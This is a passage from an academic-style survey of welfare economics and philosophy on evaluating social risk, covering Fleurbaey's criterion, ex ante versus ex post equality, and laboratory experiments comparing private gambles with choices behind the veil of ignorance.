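*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* questions whether the gamble is better for everyone in prospect, because a person's prospects depend on how one picks the person out. Both people expect 450 when picked out by name, but "whoever loses the toss" is sure to get nothing. The paper argues that the principle is therefore incomplete and can be completed in two ways. On the supervaluationist reading, the principle requires a policy only if it is better for everyone under every such description, so it does not require the gamble. On the subvaluationist reading, one suitable set of descriptions is enough, and the principle amounts to a version of utilitarianism, which the paper considers an uncharitable reading.

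### Whether people lose together

Under Fleurbaey's criterion, the value of preventing a disaster depends on how the risks to different people are correlated. Suppose a hazard gives each of two people a half chance of dying, and being alive is worth 1 and being dead 0. The expected number of deaths is one whether the hazard kills exactly one of them, strikes them independently, or kills both or neither. With the square root, preventing it is worth 0.75 in the first case, 0.625 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

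So the criterion gives the lowest priority to the hazard that may kill everybody, while many people would give it the highest. Fleurbaey thinks that they are really worried about the survival of later generations, whom the evaluator should already have counted as part of the population. That reply won't satisfy someone who thinks the end of a whole community is a loss beyond the losses to its members.

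The operations researcher Ralph Keeney argued in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risks equally. If one of two people is certain to die, the number of deaths is exactly one. If each instead has an independent half chance of dying, the risk is equal but there is a one-in-four chance that both die. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) stresses how much this conflict depends on independence. If the two risks are linked so that exactly one person dies, each can have a half chance of dying with no chance that both die. But Fleurbaey's criterion ranks this arrangement lowest. The paper also proves that when the probabilities are uncertain, sharing risks equally conflicts with avoiding uncertainty about the overall harm, however the risks are correlated and for several ways of combining the harms.

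### People who face no risk

The square-root version of the criterion also overrides preferences in some cases without clearly helping anyone. Suppose Ann can have 12.5 for certain or toss a coin for 25 or 1, while Bob gets 1 either way. The toss gives Ann 13 on average, yet the criterion ranks the certain option higher, at 5.14 compared with 5 for the toss.

Rank weights avoid this. If the worse-off person in each state has a weight of ¾ and the better-off person ¼, the toss is worth 4 and the certain option 3.875. Fleurbaey proves that generalised Gini rules, applied within each state and then averaged across states, are the only continuous and impartial rules that satisfy dominance and respect people's own expected utilities whenever nobody changes rank between states. These rules allow any degree of aversion to inequality short of absolute priority for the worst off.

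The problem returns when Ann might fall below Bob. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain, and Ann can choose between a certain 2 and a coin toss that gives her 4.2 or 0.2. Her expected result from the toss is 2.2, but the toss is worth only 1.6 under the rule, so the rule requires 2 each. If Bob had 5 or 0 instead, the rule would allow the toss.

No change of weights can solve this without giving up either dominance or aversion to inequality. An evaluator who respects Ann's preference ranks her toss above 2 each. A shared toss in which both people get 2.9 or both get 0.9 is worse than 2 each, because both expect only 1.9. So Ann's toss should be better than the shared toss. But with the weights ¾ and ¼, 2.9 each is better than 4.2 and 2, and 0.9 each is better than 0.2 and 2, so dominance requires ranking the shared toss higher. Fleurbaey generalises this into a theorem that an evaluator who accepts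 dominance, and who respects the preferences of any group that shares a risk while everyone else faces none, must maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities. This is a stronger argument for utilitarianism than Harsanyi's, because the unanimity it relies on doesn't depend on some members of the group losing while others win.

In practice, only the dead face no risk, so the criterion makes the acceptability of a risk depend on how well past generations lived. Fleurbaey replies that this is less strange than it sounds. Under the rank-weighted rules, future people may take whatever risks they like as long as they stay better off than their ancestors, which resembles the aim of sustainable development. He also points out that the bystander provides some information about the final distribution. If Bob has a utility of 2, the lowest utility cannot be higher than 2, and Ann's gamble may push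 it lower. An evaluator could instead leave out the dead. This could cause some inconsistency over time, but Fleurbaey expects that to be rare in practice because most choices also affect people now alive. Calling a risk regrettable does not imply that anyone should forbid it, since a ban might leave people equal but miserable.

The comparison with sustainability is persuasive for parents and grandchildren, but less so for people who lived centuries ago. For example, if historians discovered that medieval peasants had lived better than anyone thought, a policymaker who followed the criterion might have to cancel a vaccine programme.

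### Fair chances and equal results together

An impartial observer can use Fleurbaey's criterion too. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, replace their earlier formula with

V(z, ℓ) = Σₓ ℓ(x) φ⁻¹(Σᵢ zᵢφ(Uᵢ(x))),

where ℓ(x) is the probability of outcome x, zᵢ the observer's chance of being person i, and φ⁻¹ the inverse of φ. Suppose Ann and Bob can toss for an indivisible good or accept a compromise that each considers exactly as good as the toss. With the square root as φ, the earlier formula gives both options 0.71. The new one gives the toss 0.25 and the compromise 0.5.

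As in the earlier formula, the preference for real chances over accidents of birth makes φ concave, but here a concave φ means aversion to unequal results. An observer cannot have both concerns by accepting both sets of axioms if there are at least three people and their preferences are sufficiently varied. Grant and colleagues prove that only a utilitarian observer then satisfies both sets, and that observer has neither concern.

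A planner could instead average the scores for equal prospects and equal results, which gives 0.25 for the fixed prospect, 0.375 for the toss and 0.5 for the shared fate. Fleurbaey objects that such averages have the faults of both rules. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) look for a way to include fair chances in the assessment of results in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose changing what the evaluator distributes, so that each person's claim depends on a combination of final and expected well-being. If the two count equally, the winner of the toss has 0.75 and the loser 0.25, while the fixed prospect still gives 1 and 0. The square-root equivalents are then 0.25 for the fixed prospect, 0.47 for the toss and 0.5 for the shared fate. This ranking places the toss above the fixed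 prospect, as Diamond does, and still puts the shared fate first, but someone has to decide how much a lost chance is worth to the person who lost it.

### A puzzle about a single person's well-being

All these rules assume that one utility scale can measure both how well off people are and how they evaluate gambles. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) makes this assumption hard to maintain by proving that no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore people's attitudes to risk when it assesses situations without risk.

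Suppose Ann considers a coin toss for $100 or nothing as good as $25 for certain, while Bob considers it as good as $50 for certain. If attitudes to risk don't affect how well off people are when there is no risk, and the two are alike in other ways, they are equally well off whenever they have the same amount of money. Bob with $50 is then better off than Ann with $25, so if we respect their preferences, Bob is better off facing the toss than Ann is. But they will have the same money and be equally well off whichever way the coin lands, so by dominance they are equally well off facing the toss.

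A related paper, whose abstract appears in Institut Louis Bachelier's *FLEURBAEY Marc*, describes three ways to resolve the conflict between fairness, rationality and people's preferences about risk. Society can stop deferring to those preferences and use the expected utility of an equally distributed level of well-being, with a somewhat arbitrary utility function. It can give up expected utility for social decisions and compare people's certainty equivalents, here $25 and $50. Or it can let attitudes to risk affect comparisons of well-being even when nothing is at risk. The last option raises again Sen and Weymark's doubt that choices between gambles measure welfare.

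### When people disagree about the probabilities

When people disagree about the probabilities, even a utilitarian may have to overrule a unanimous preference. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann gives the first of two states a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives it 0.4. A prospect gives Ann 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and it gives Bob the reverse. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer it to a certain 0. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because Ann and Bob each consider a different state more likely. If the possible loss were 22 instead of 10, each would still expect a gain, of 3.2, but their utilities would add up to −2 in either state.

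Mongin and Pivato present this as an instance of a general impossibility. Suppose that two individuals and the evaluator each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the evaluator follows every unanimous preference, and the individuals agree about at least one pair of prospects. Then individuals with different utilities for the outcomes must have the same probabilities. By the Pareto principle, the evaluator's ranking is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the sum weights Ann's utilities by her probabilities and Bob's by his, and in general no single set of probabilities and utilities can reproduce the ranking. Relaxing expected utility theory doesn't help much, because the conflict remains even if the evaluator only respects dominance.

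Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed following unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. The evaluator then adds up utilities for outcomes and uses a weighted average of people's probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show how this can lead to a bad choice. Ann and Bob start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three states. Ann then learns that the third state is false, and Bob learns that the first is false, so both give the second state a probability of about 0.04. A prospect would pay each of them 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second. Both think they have a 96% chance of winning, so an evaluator following the restricted principle would accept the prospect. But anyone who combined their evidence would know that the second state is true and that both will get nothing.

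This supports Fleurbaey's view that an evaluator should ask what people would want if they knew more. But Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that there may be no final description of the results. For example, a patient's recovery is an outcome in one description but an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one, since the patient may later relapse. In a case they construct, the evaluator's preference between two options reverses each time the description becomes more detailed, while the individuals' preferences stay the same.

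## Experiments that compare a private gamble with a choice behind the veil

Several of the arguments so far depend on whether people are more averse to inequality than to risk. If they are, a planner who shares their attitudes has a reason to toss a coin between two patients, and Harsanyi's observer is a poor model of how people judge societies. Economists have tried to measure the difference with paid experiments that compare people's choices in a private gamble with their choices behind the veil.

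A cautious choice behind the veil has two possible motives. Suppose an experimenter offers you and a stranger either €4 each or €12 for one of you and nothing for the other, with a coin toss to decide who gets the €12. The second option gives you €6 on average, but you choose the €4. You may be afraid of ending up with nothing, or you may dislike an outcome in which one person gets everything, whoever it is. Economists call this an identification problem. Both motives lead to the same choice, so watching more people make that choice does not show which motive they have.

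The solution is to offer you the same gamble without the stranger. You now choose between €4 for certain and a coin toss for €12 or nothing, and nobody receives the other amount. Your own prospects are unchanged, so if you care only about yourself, you should choose the same way. If you accept the toss here but wanted €4 each behind the veil, the stranger's presence changed your choice.

### Dividing twelve euros

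Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, used this method with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. Player A starts with 12 points, worth €1 each, and player B starts with none. The chooser decides how many points A transfers to B, and half of every transferred point is lost. A transfer of t points leaves A with 12 − t and B with t/2, so a transfer of 8 gives them 4 each. A chooser who is equally likely to be A or B expects to earn 6 − t/4, so full equality lowers the expected payoff from €6 to €4.

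The design needs this loss because, without it, anyone even slightly averse to risk would choose an equal split in the private gamble, and researchers could not detect any further wish for equality behind the veil.

Behind the veil, participants chose the transfer before learning whether they were A or B, and they knew their own choice would count. In the private gamble, a die decided which of the two amounts they got, and nobody received the other. In a third version, a dictator game, participants knew from the start that they were A. All 167 students took the private gamble; 131 also chose behind the veil, and the other 36 played the dictator game. The average transfers were as follows.

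| | Dictator game | Private gamble | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.61 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

The veil more than doubled transfers compared with the dictator game, but most of the caution behind it also appeared in private gambles, where there was no second person, leaving a difference of 0.41 points. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on the test. A test that treats the 167 gambles and the 131 veil choices as coming from unrelated people gives a p of 0.203, so a difference this large would be unsurprising even if the second person had no effect. But that test counts the wide variation in how cautious people are as noise. When Hörisch compared each of the 131 participants' veil choice with the same person's private gamble, p fell to 0.037. The women account for this result, with a p of 0.006, compared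 with 0.790 for the men.

Individual choices varied more than the averages show. Behind the veil, 35% of participants transferred more than in the private gamble, 21% less and 44% the same amount. Among women, 60% transferred more. Among men, 24% transferred more and 23% less, so the men's average hardly moved although almost half of them changed their choice.

Few participants behaved as Rawls expected. The share who chose 4 each rose from 4.2% in the private gamble to 13.7% behind the veil, where it was 25% for women and 8.8% for men. Still, these few matter for the dispute between Rawls and the utilitarians, who had argued that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin. Fourteen participants chose full equality behind the veil without insuring themselves fully in the private gamble, while only three chose 8 points in both. Most people who followed maximin therefore did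 so for some reason other than extreme fear for themselves. (Extreme fear would not have to be infinite here. Participants could transfer only whole points, so a constant relative risk aversion of about 4 is enough to make 8 the best choice.)

Another possible reason, besides a dislike of inequality, is caution on behalf of the second person, who also faces a gamble. Buchak recommends such caution. Hörisch looked for one version of this motive by asking participants whether they had transferred more or less than the average person in the private gamble. If they were adjusting to what the other person would want, those who thought themselves unusually bold should have become more cautious behind the veil. Their answers did not predict the change. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, since people may be careful with a stranger's money without believing that the stranger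 is more timid than they are. The instructions also differed slightly, since those for the private gamble described an odd or even throw of a die and did not mention players A and B.

In the first version of the paper, Hörisch (2007) concluded that only women showed a concern for equality in addition to their reaction to risk. In the published article, the same economist, now named Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), attributes this concern to "many subjects" and does not mention sex in the abstract. The results reported in 2008 support the broader statement if "many" means about a third of the participants. But a fifth of them moved in the opposite direction, and among the men the two groups were about equally large.

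### An average that hides opposite types

A second experiment found almost no difference between choices in a private gamble and choices behind the veil. Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, divided 192 students at the University of Alicante into three groups. One group knew which player would get the larger prize, another chose behind the veil, and the third faced the same prizes as private lotteries. Each student made 24 choices, each from four pairs of prizes.

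They assumed that people behind the veil or in the lottery value a pair of prizes at

μ − γσ,

where μ is the average prize, σ is half the gap between the prizes, and γ measures aversion to the gap. If γ is 0, only the average matters. If γ is 1, the value equals the smaller prize, which is maximin. The estimates were 0.316 for the lottery and 0.347 behind the veil, so both groups were about a third of the way from the average to maximin. At these estimates, a prize pair of 12 and 0 is worth 4.10 in the lottery and 3.92 behind the veil. For people who knew their position, the estimate was 0.267, significantly lower than behind the veil.

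The difference between the lottery and the veil was not significant. In the published version, *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) conclude that risk aversion alone can explain choices behind the veil. That is somewhat stronger than their estimates justify. If we treat the two groups as independent, the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.07 for the difference. So the data are compatible with no additional concern for equality, but also with enough concern to make people about a fifth more averse to the gap behind the veil than in the lottery.

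A more serious problem is that experiments with separate groups can compare only averages. If half of the people become more cautious behind the veil and the other half less cautious, the averages may match even though nobody treats the two choices alike. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018) found something close to this among 92 students at Xiamen University in China, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*.

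Each student divided money between a low reward x and a high reward y, subject to qx + y = z, where z is the budget and q is the price of equality. If q is 2, adding one yuan to the low reward takes two from the high one. They made this choice for 40 budgets, with prices from 1 to 5, once as a private gamble and once behind the veil with an anonymous partner. At the end, the experimenters selected one of the 80 decisions for payment.

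On average, students allocated almost the same amount to the low reward in the gamble (30.38 yuan) as behind the veil (30.26 yuan). But when Heufer and colleagues compared the 40 pairs of choices separately for each student, 24 students gave the low reward significantly more behind the veil and 17 gave it significantly less. The other 51 showed no clear difference, although some students' choices may have varied too much for the test to detect one. At the 5% level, about five of the 92 students would be expected to show a significant difference by chance alone.

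They then used a method that does not depend on averages. Suppose q is 2 and z is 120, so a student can choose 40 for both rewards or 10 for the low one and 100 for the high one. If she takes the certain 40 in the gamble but chooses 10 and 100 behind the veil, she accepts a spread between two people that she would not accept as a private risk, presumably because it produces more money in total. The opposite pattern indicates a taste for equality. By this test, 30 students were more averse to the spread behind the veil than in the gamble, and 26 were less averse. For 16, the same preferences could explain both sets of choices, and the other 20 showed each pattern at least once.

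Most students chose very consistently, which matters because these categories would mean little if the choices had been careless. The median student's own choices implied that the student could have been equally satisfied with 98% of the money. For simulated students who chose at random under the same restrictions, the figure was 81%.

The individual results still warrant caution, because each student finished all 40 decisions of one kind before starting the other 40. Half of the sessions began with the gamble and half with the veil, and the order made no difference on average. But if some students became bolder during the experiment and others more timid, the changes would cancel out in the average and still look like social preferences in the individual comparisons. Mixing the two kinds of decision would have made this less likely.

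### Imagined societies and lives

Laboratory payments are small, and few people would see a payment of €12 as representing their position in society. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) instead asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, which is high. Someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 values an even chance of an income of $50,000 or $100,000 the same as a certain income of about $66,700. With a risk aversion of 3, the equivalent certain income is about $63,200.

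They measured inequality aversion separately, as willingness to pay to live in a more equal society. Most people were willing to pay something, which Harsanyi's self-interested gambler would not do if their own prospects stayed the same. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality than others.

This kind of inequality aversion differs a little from a planner's. People who would pay to live in an equal society may think inequality unjust, but they may also expect more crime in an unequal society or dislike being poorer than their neighbours. In the model that Carlsson and colleagues use, extra income for a very rich person can reduce social welfare, presumably because the resulting inequality harms everyone else more than the income benefits the rich person.

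*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people in the United Kingdom. The survey described five lives, ranging from someone with a job they love and close friends to someone who is lonely, poor and too ill to work. In a medical scenario, respondents could keep a middling life for certain or accept a gamble between a better life and a worse one. They then took the role of a policymaker who could give everybody the middling life or make most people better off and the rest worse off. The policy would affect the respondents too, but they did not know how.

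The survey began with a one-in-two chance of the worse life and lowered it step by step until the respondent accepted. If someone is indifferent at probability p, expected utility theory implies that the possible loss weighs (1 − p)/p times as much as the possible gain. In each choice that did not involve death, the median respondent refused a one-in-two risk for themselves but accepted one in five, which implies a ratio of about 2.2. In the policy choices, the median respondent refused one in five but accepted one in ten, which implies a ratio of about 6.1.

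Across all the choices that did not involve death, 73% of respondents were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves (this figure may include some ties). The two attitudes had a correlation of 0.62, and Michaelson notes that earlier studies also found them correlated. Some correlation is unavoidable when respondents are members of the imagined society, because a choice about inequality is then partly a choice about their own risk. Heufer and colleagues avoid this overlap by looking only at how a student's choices change behind the veil, and they find no clear relation between that change and the student's caution in the gamble.

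Cooper and colleagues also calculate equally distributed equivalents for the United Kingdom, where average life satisfaction is 7.45 out of 10. Based on the average of respondents' utilities, the existing distribution is as good as everyone having 6.99 when measured by the personal gambles, or 6.53 when measured by the policy choices. So people would give up about half a point of average life satisfaction for complete equality if they applied their private attitude to risk to the whole country, and almost a full point if they applied their attitude to inequality. These figures depend on people understanding very small probabilities, since some respondents refused even one-in-a-million risks. Correcting for a typical tendency to overweight such risks reduces the amounts people would give up, but not to zero.

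The survey is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments about the effect of adding a second person, because the setting changes along with the number of people. A patient decides about treatment, while a policymaker may cause others to become ill. Respondents might refuse to harm some people to benefit others even if they didn't object to the resulting inequality. They also always answered the personal questions first, which may have affected their later answers.

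### Wording, and people with nothing at stake

Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, tested the effect of the setting more directly. They gave 252 students at the University of Hannover the same twelve sets of five amounts to rank from best to worst. One set contained €30,000 five times. The researchers paid a few randomly selected students a thousandth of the amounts, so a student could earn up to €125.

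One group was told that the amounts were lottery prizes. A second group was told that they were incomes in an imaginary country, although each student's ranking still affected only their own payment. In the third group, one selected student's ranking decided the payments of that student and four others. In the fourth, the selected student acted as a planner and received nothing, but their ranking decided the payments of five other people. Nobody knew in advance which of the five amounts they might get. In the third and fourth groups, the selected student had to come to the front of the lecture hall.

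The first two groups had the same financial incentives, yet the correlation between their median rankings was only 0.645. The correlation between the second group's ranking and the planners' was 0.943. Calling the amounts incomes instead of prizes apparently changed people's judgments more than replacing their own payment with other people's did. The lottery group took part a year later than the others, so some of the difference may have another cause. Still, the wording alone may produce a difference in any experiment that describes the private gamble as a lottery and the veil as a society.

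Seven of the twelve sets had the same average, so anyone who simply disliked risk or inequality would rank them from the least spread out to the most. The lottery group's ranking correlated with that order at 0.964, while the ranking by students who decided for themselves and four others correlated with it at −0.018. These students still preferred moderate inequality to large inequality, but they ranked the set with complete equality unusually low. Traub and colleagues conclude that they were generally more averse to inequality than the other participants but avoided extremes, including complete equality. No single number for inequality aversion can describe such a ranking, because every inequality-averse rule places complete equality first when the average is the same.

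Some of the rankings may have been mistakes. In four pairs of sets, the lowest amount in one was higher than the highest amount in the other. The students who decided for themselves and others ranked these pairs the wrong way round about 20% of the time, compared with 8% in the lottery group. A preference for equality could explain ranking €30,000 for everybody above an unequal set that starts at €35,000. But in less obvious cases, where one set was better at every rank, reversals were not significantly more common when the better set was also more unequal.

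Comparing stakeholders with outsiders can also show how having a stake affects choices. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, asked participants to divide a sum of money among three people who already had low, medium and high endowments. Stakeholders were among the three but did not know which endowment was theirs. The outsiders gained nothing from the division. Some, whom the researchers call ideal observers, received the same endowment in every round, and others received a low, medium or high endowment of their own.

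The ideal observers proposed significantly more equal divisions than the stakeholders did. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the stakeholders' choices to their attitudes to risk. A personal stake therefore does not necessarily make people more cautious, since someone who might be the lucky one may want to keep the gamble. Outsiders with their own endowment were less impartial than the ideal observers and tended to favour the stakeholder in the same position as themselves.

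Traub and colleagues found the opposite difference, with stakeholders more averse to inequality than planners. The tasks are hard to compare because one group of students ranked ready-made distributions with different totals, while the other divided a sum among people with unequal endowments. Earlier questionnaires do not resolve this disagreement either. In one by Yoram Amiel and colleagues, detached observers were more willing than involved ones to accept transfers from the poor to the rich. In another, by Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert, judgments about private risk differed most from those of an outside observer, and choices behind the veil fell in between. This order would be expected if choices behind the veil reflect both people's attitudes to their own risk and their views about other people's incomes.

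### Why the results differ

The size of the stakes explains part of the disagreement. Someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, the median that Carlsson and colleagues found, would transfer 7 of the 12 points in Hörisch's private gamble if they considered only the money in the experiment. The average transfer was 3.07 points, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 0.4. People may be much more cautious about their income than about €12, or they may be more cautious in hypothetical choices than in choices with real money. Hörisch cites two related experiments with real payments in which about a fifth of people chose in line with maximin. In an experiment with unpaid decisions by Gregory Mitchell and colleagues, which Hörisch also cites, 65% to 83% did.

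The veil's effect on choices also depends on the price of equality. For a budget of 140 yuan, the demand curves that Heufer and colleagues estimated imply that when raising the low reward by one yuan costs two, students classified as favouring equality give it about 7 yuan more behind the veil than in the gamble. When it costs five, they give it only about 1 yuan more. Students who favour a larger total give the low reward about 11 yuan less behind the veil at the first price and almost the same amount at the second. An experiment that makes equality very expensive may therefore make everyone appear to treat the veil as a private gamble, even if many of them care about other people's results.

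Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. About two-thirds of the students in Hörisch's experiment were men. Weighting men and women equally would raise the average difference between the gamble and the veil from 0.41 points to 0.70. But the effect of sex varies across experiments. In the Alicante experiment, women behind the veil were less averse to the gap than men. Findings on political views also differ. Left-wing voters were more averse to inequality in the study by Carlsson and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues found no relation to politics, and suggest that questions about life satisfaction may not trigger the loyalties that questions about money do.

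In the Alicante experiment, repeated payments probably reduced concern about inequality. Students made 24 choices and received the total, about €12 on average, so each choice involved at most about 50 cents. They also changed roles at random from round to round, so much of the inequality between them would cancel out by the end. Only one of the two partners' choices counted in each round, whereas in Hörisch's experiment every participant's choice took effect once. This, like the repeated payments, could have made the second person seem less important.

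Even a perfectly matched gamble can't show whether people dislike inequality or are careful with other people's money. Experimenters can separate these motives by keeping each person's chances fixed and changing only whether people win together. In an experiment by Yoram Kroll and Liema Davidovitz, which Traub and colleagues describe, groups of children faced the same individual risk but could choose whether candy bars would end up distributed equally or unequally. They generally preferred the equal distribution. Each child's chances were the same either way, so neither fear for themselves nor caution on behalf of the others explains this preference.

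## Experiments in which people allocate risks among others

The children who chose how to distribute candy bars were also choosing for themselves. If an experimenter pays the chooser a fixed amount and lets them decide only what other people get, self-interest cannot explain the choice, which instead reflects an opinion about other people's prospects, their final results or the group's total.

A chooser who would rather toss a coin between Ann and Bob than give Ann the money outright must care about their prospects. A choice between that toss and one in which both win or both lose is harder to interpret, because the shared fate makes the results equal but also puts the total at risk. The experimenter can also ask again after chance has settled part of the result, to learn whether people keep to one view.

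Choosers who gain nothing either way have less reason to think hard about their answers, so two of the experiments below give choosers a stake but keep their own risk constant.

### Five ways to spread a risk over ten people

Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, put 55 students in Rotterdam into groups of eleven. Each student made choices for the other ten, and the researchers carried out one decision by one student per group. That student received €7.50 whatever they had chosen. In one set of choices, the ten others could receive money in five ways:

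- separate lotteries, with a coin toss for each person between €10 and €5
- a shared lottery, with one toss that gives all ten people €10 or all ten €5
- a random half, in which a draw picks five people to get €10 and the rest get €5
- a half picked by student number, in which the five people whose ID digits have the lowest sums get €10
- €7.50 for everyone

Two further sets used other odds and amounts, always with an average of €7.50. The shares below combine all three.

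| Choice | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| Random half or half picked by student number | 68% |
| Separate lotteries or half picked by student number | 77% |
| Shared lottery or half picked by student number | 64% |
| €7.50 each or half picked by student number | 65% |
| Separate lotteries or random half | 73% |
| Shared lottery or random half | 61% |
| €7.50 each or random half | 64% |
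| Separate lotteries or shared lottery | 58% |
| €7.50 each or shared lottery | 56% |
| €7.50 each or separate lotteries | 53% |

The last two results are statistically compatible with an even split.

Picking half the people at random and picking half by student number differ only in people's prospects, and about two-thirds of the choices favoured equal prospects. The digits of a student number are also accidental, like eye colour in Harsanyi's example of the draft, but most of these students still wanted a new lottery.

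If the recipients care only about their own money and all value it alike, a planner who adds up their expected utilities is indifferent between the first four allocations, because an average of five people get €10 in each. The students clearly were not indifferent, but the rest of their ranking is harder to interpret. They preferred a shared lottery to a random half, as people would if they disliked unequal results, but they also preferred separate lotteries to a shared one, even though separate lotteries usually lead to unequal results.

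Rohde and Rohde fitted a formula that scores each allocation by its inequality of prospects, expected inequality of results, risk to each individual and risk to the total. The estimated weights were, in that order, −0.324, 0.680, −1.157 and 0.357, each applied to the logarithm of 1 plus the relevant standard deviation. Separate lotteries score 0.16, €7.50 each scores 0, the shared lottery scores −0.29, the random half −0.60 and the half picked by student number −1.00. Taken literally, the weights mean that the students disliked unequal prospects and individual risk but liked unequal results and risk to the total.

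Rohde and Rohde found the last two attitudes surprising, and the estimates do not establish them firmly. When the formula included only the inequality of results, its weight became negative, −0.295. The reason is that inequality and risk to the total are two parts of the same quantity. If everyone has the same prospects,

expected variance among the recipients + variance of the group's average = variance of one person's payoff.

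For the toss between €10 and €5, the right-hand side is 6.25. This is all inequality with a random half, all risk to the group with a shared lottery, and 5.625 inequality plus 0.625 risk to the group with separate lotteries. So as long as individual risks stay the same, reducing one part increases the other. Researchers can therefore separate attitudes to inequality from attitudes to group risk only by assuming something about the shape of people's preferences, such as the logarithmic form used here.

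The identity also rules out the explanation that every student weighed the two variances against each other at a fixed rate. Separate lotteries lie between the other two allocations, so a student who used a fixed rate and preferred them to the shared lottery would like the random half even more. But 58% of choices favoured separate lotteries over the shared one, and only 27% favoured the random half over separate lotteries. Some students may have valued giving each person their own draw. Rohde and Rohde suggest that people may also want to leave more to chance to feel less responsible for the result.

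### Whether people should win and lose together

Because of this trade-off, a choice between shared and opposite fortunes shows only which of two concerns is stronger. In a 1988 survey by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, students had to decide how to rescue miners trapped in two mines. Most preferred attempting both rescues, with an even chance of losing everyone, to saving the miners in one location chosen at random. They accepted a greater risk to the group so that everybody would have the same fate.

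Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, found no such majority among 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam, who made hypothetical choices about two equally large groups of people. The researchers used risk apportionment, a method in which the chooser decides whether two harms should occur in the same state of the world or in different states. For example, the people in each group would live 40 more years, but would lose 10 of those years in one of two equally likely states. If both losses occur in the same state, the groups are always equal, with either 30 or 40 years each. If the losses occur in different states, one group has 30 years and the other 40, whichever state occurs.

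About 52% of participants usually separated the losses, which keeps total life-years constant but makes the groups unequal. The rest usually combined them. Participants who were averse to risk for a single group were more likely to separate the losses, which makes sense if they also disliked risk to the total.

Participants agreed much more about prospects. When they could either let chance decide which group lost 10 years or impose the loss on a particular group, 84% usually let chance decide. This preference had no significant relation to risk aversion, which Attema and colleagues take as evidence against simple utilitarian theories, in which the two attitudes have the same source. The missing correlation is weak evidence, though, because so many participants shared the preference that there was little variation for risk aversion to explain. The 84% majority is stronger evidence, since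 Harsanyi's sum gives no reason to prefer either option.

The kind of good at stake may also matter. Attema and colleagues cite a survey of the Spanish population by Ignacio Abásolo and Aki Tsuchiya, in which people were more averse to social risk than to unequal results when the outcome was health, and the reverse when it was income.

Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, tried to measure all these attitudes in the same person. They paired 158 participants at a university in Lima and gave each person 178 decisions of four kinds. In the first kind, participants divided money with their partner without risk, which measures altruism. In the second, they chose how much to receive in each of two equally likely states, and the partner received the same amount as they did, so any caution reflects attitudes to risk. The third kind offered the same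 choices, but the partner received the amount the participant had chosen for the other state. If the participant chose 30 in one state and 60 in the other, the partner got 60 and 30. In the fourth, participants set the probabilities of two outcomes, one that favoured them, such as 85 for themselves and 5 for the partner, and one that favoured the partner.

Participants chose the same amount in both states 51% more often when fortunes were opposite than when they were shared. Their own risks were the same in the two tasks, so the difference must come from the effect on the partner or from comparison with the partner. Opposite fortunes also make the pair's total certain, which should have encouraged anyone worried about the total to take more risk. The dislike of unequal results evidently outweighed this, although some of it may have been a dislike of falling behind the partner, which an impartial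 spectator could not feel.

Feldman and López Vargas then estimated preferences separately for each of the 118 participants whose choices were consistent enough. The median relative risk aversion was 1.7. Median selfishness was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 means giving both people equal weight and 1 means caring only about oneself. About four-fifths of these participants had a noticeable aversion to inequality. The median participant put about 21% of the weight they gave to inequality on prospects and 79% on results, but about a third of participants gave prospects more weight. As in the health experiment, people who cared more about equal prospects were not noticeably more or less tolerant of risk.

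An experiment in eastern Uganda gave a different result. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, asked 320 villagers to choose one of eight options for themselves and an anonymous partner, ranging from 7,000 shillings for certain to an even chance of 22,000 or nothing. Under shared fortunes, both people received the same amount, whether high or low, while under opposite fortunes one received the high amount and the other the low one. Compared with their choices under shared fortunes, 41% of participants took more risk under opposite fortunes, 33% took less and 26% chose the same option. Clist and colleagues call the largest group ex post inequality seeking.

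They suggest that where people expect the successful to share, it matters less who receives the money, so villagers may welcome a partner's gain even when it leaves them with less than the partner. But the partners were anonymous, and the groups were about the same size whether the partner came from the same village or another, so any such norm would have to work without a realistic prospect of sharing. Another possibility is that villagers worry about the pair's total, since even the riskiest option guarantees the pair 22,000 shillings when their fortunes are opposite.

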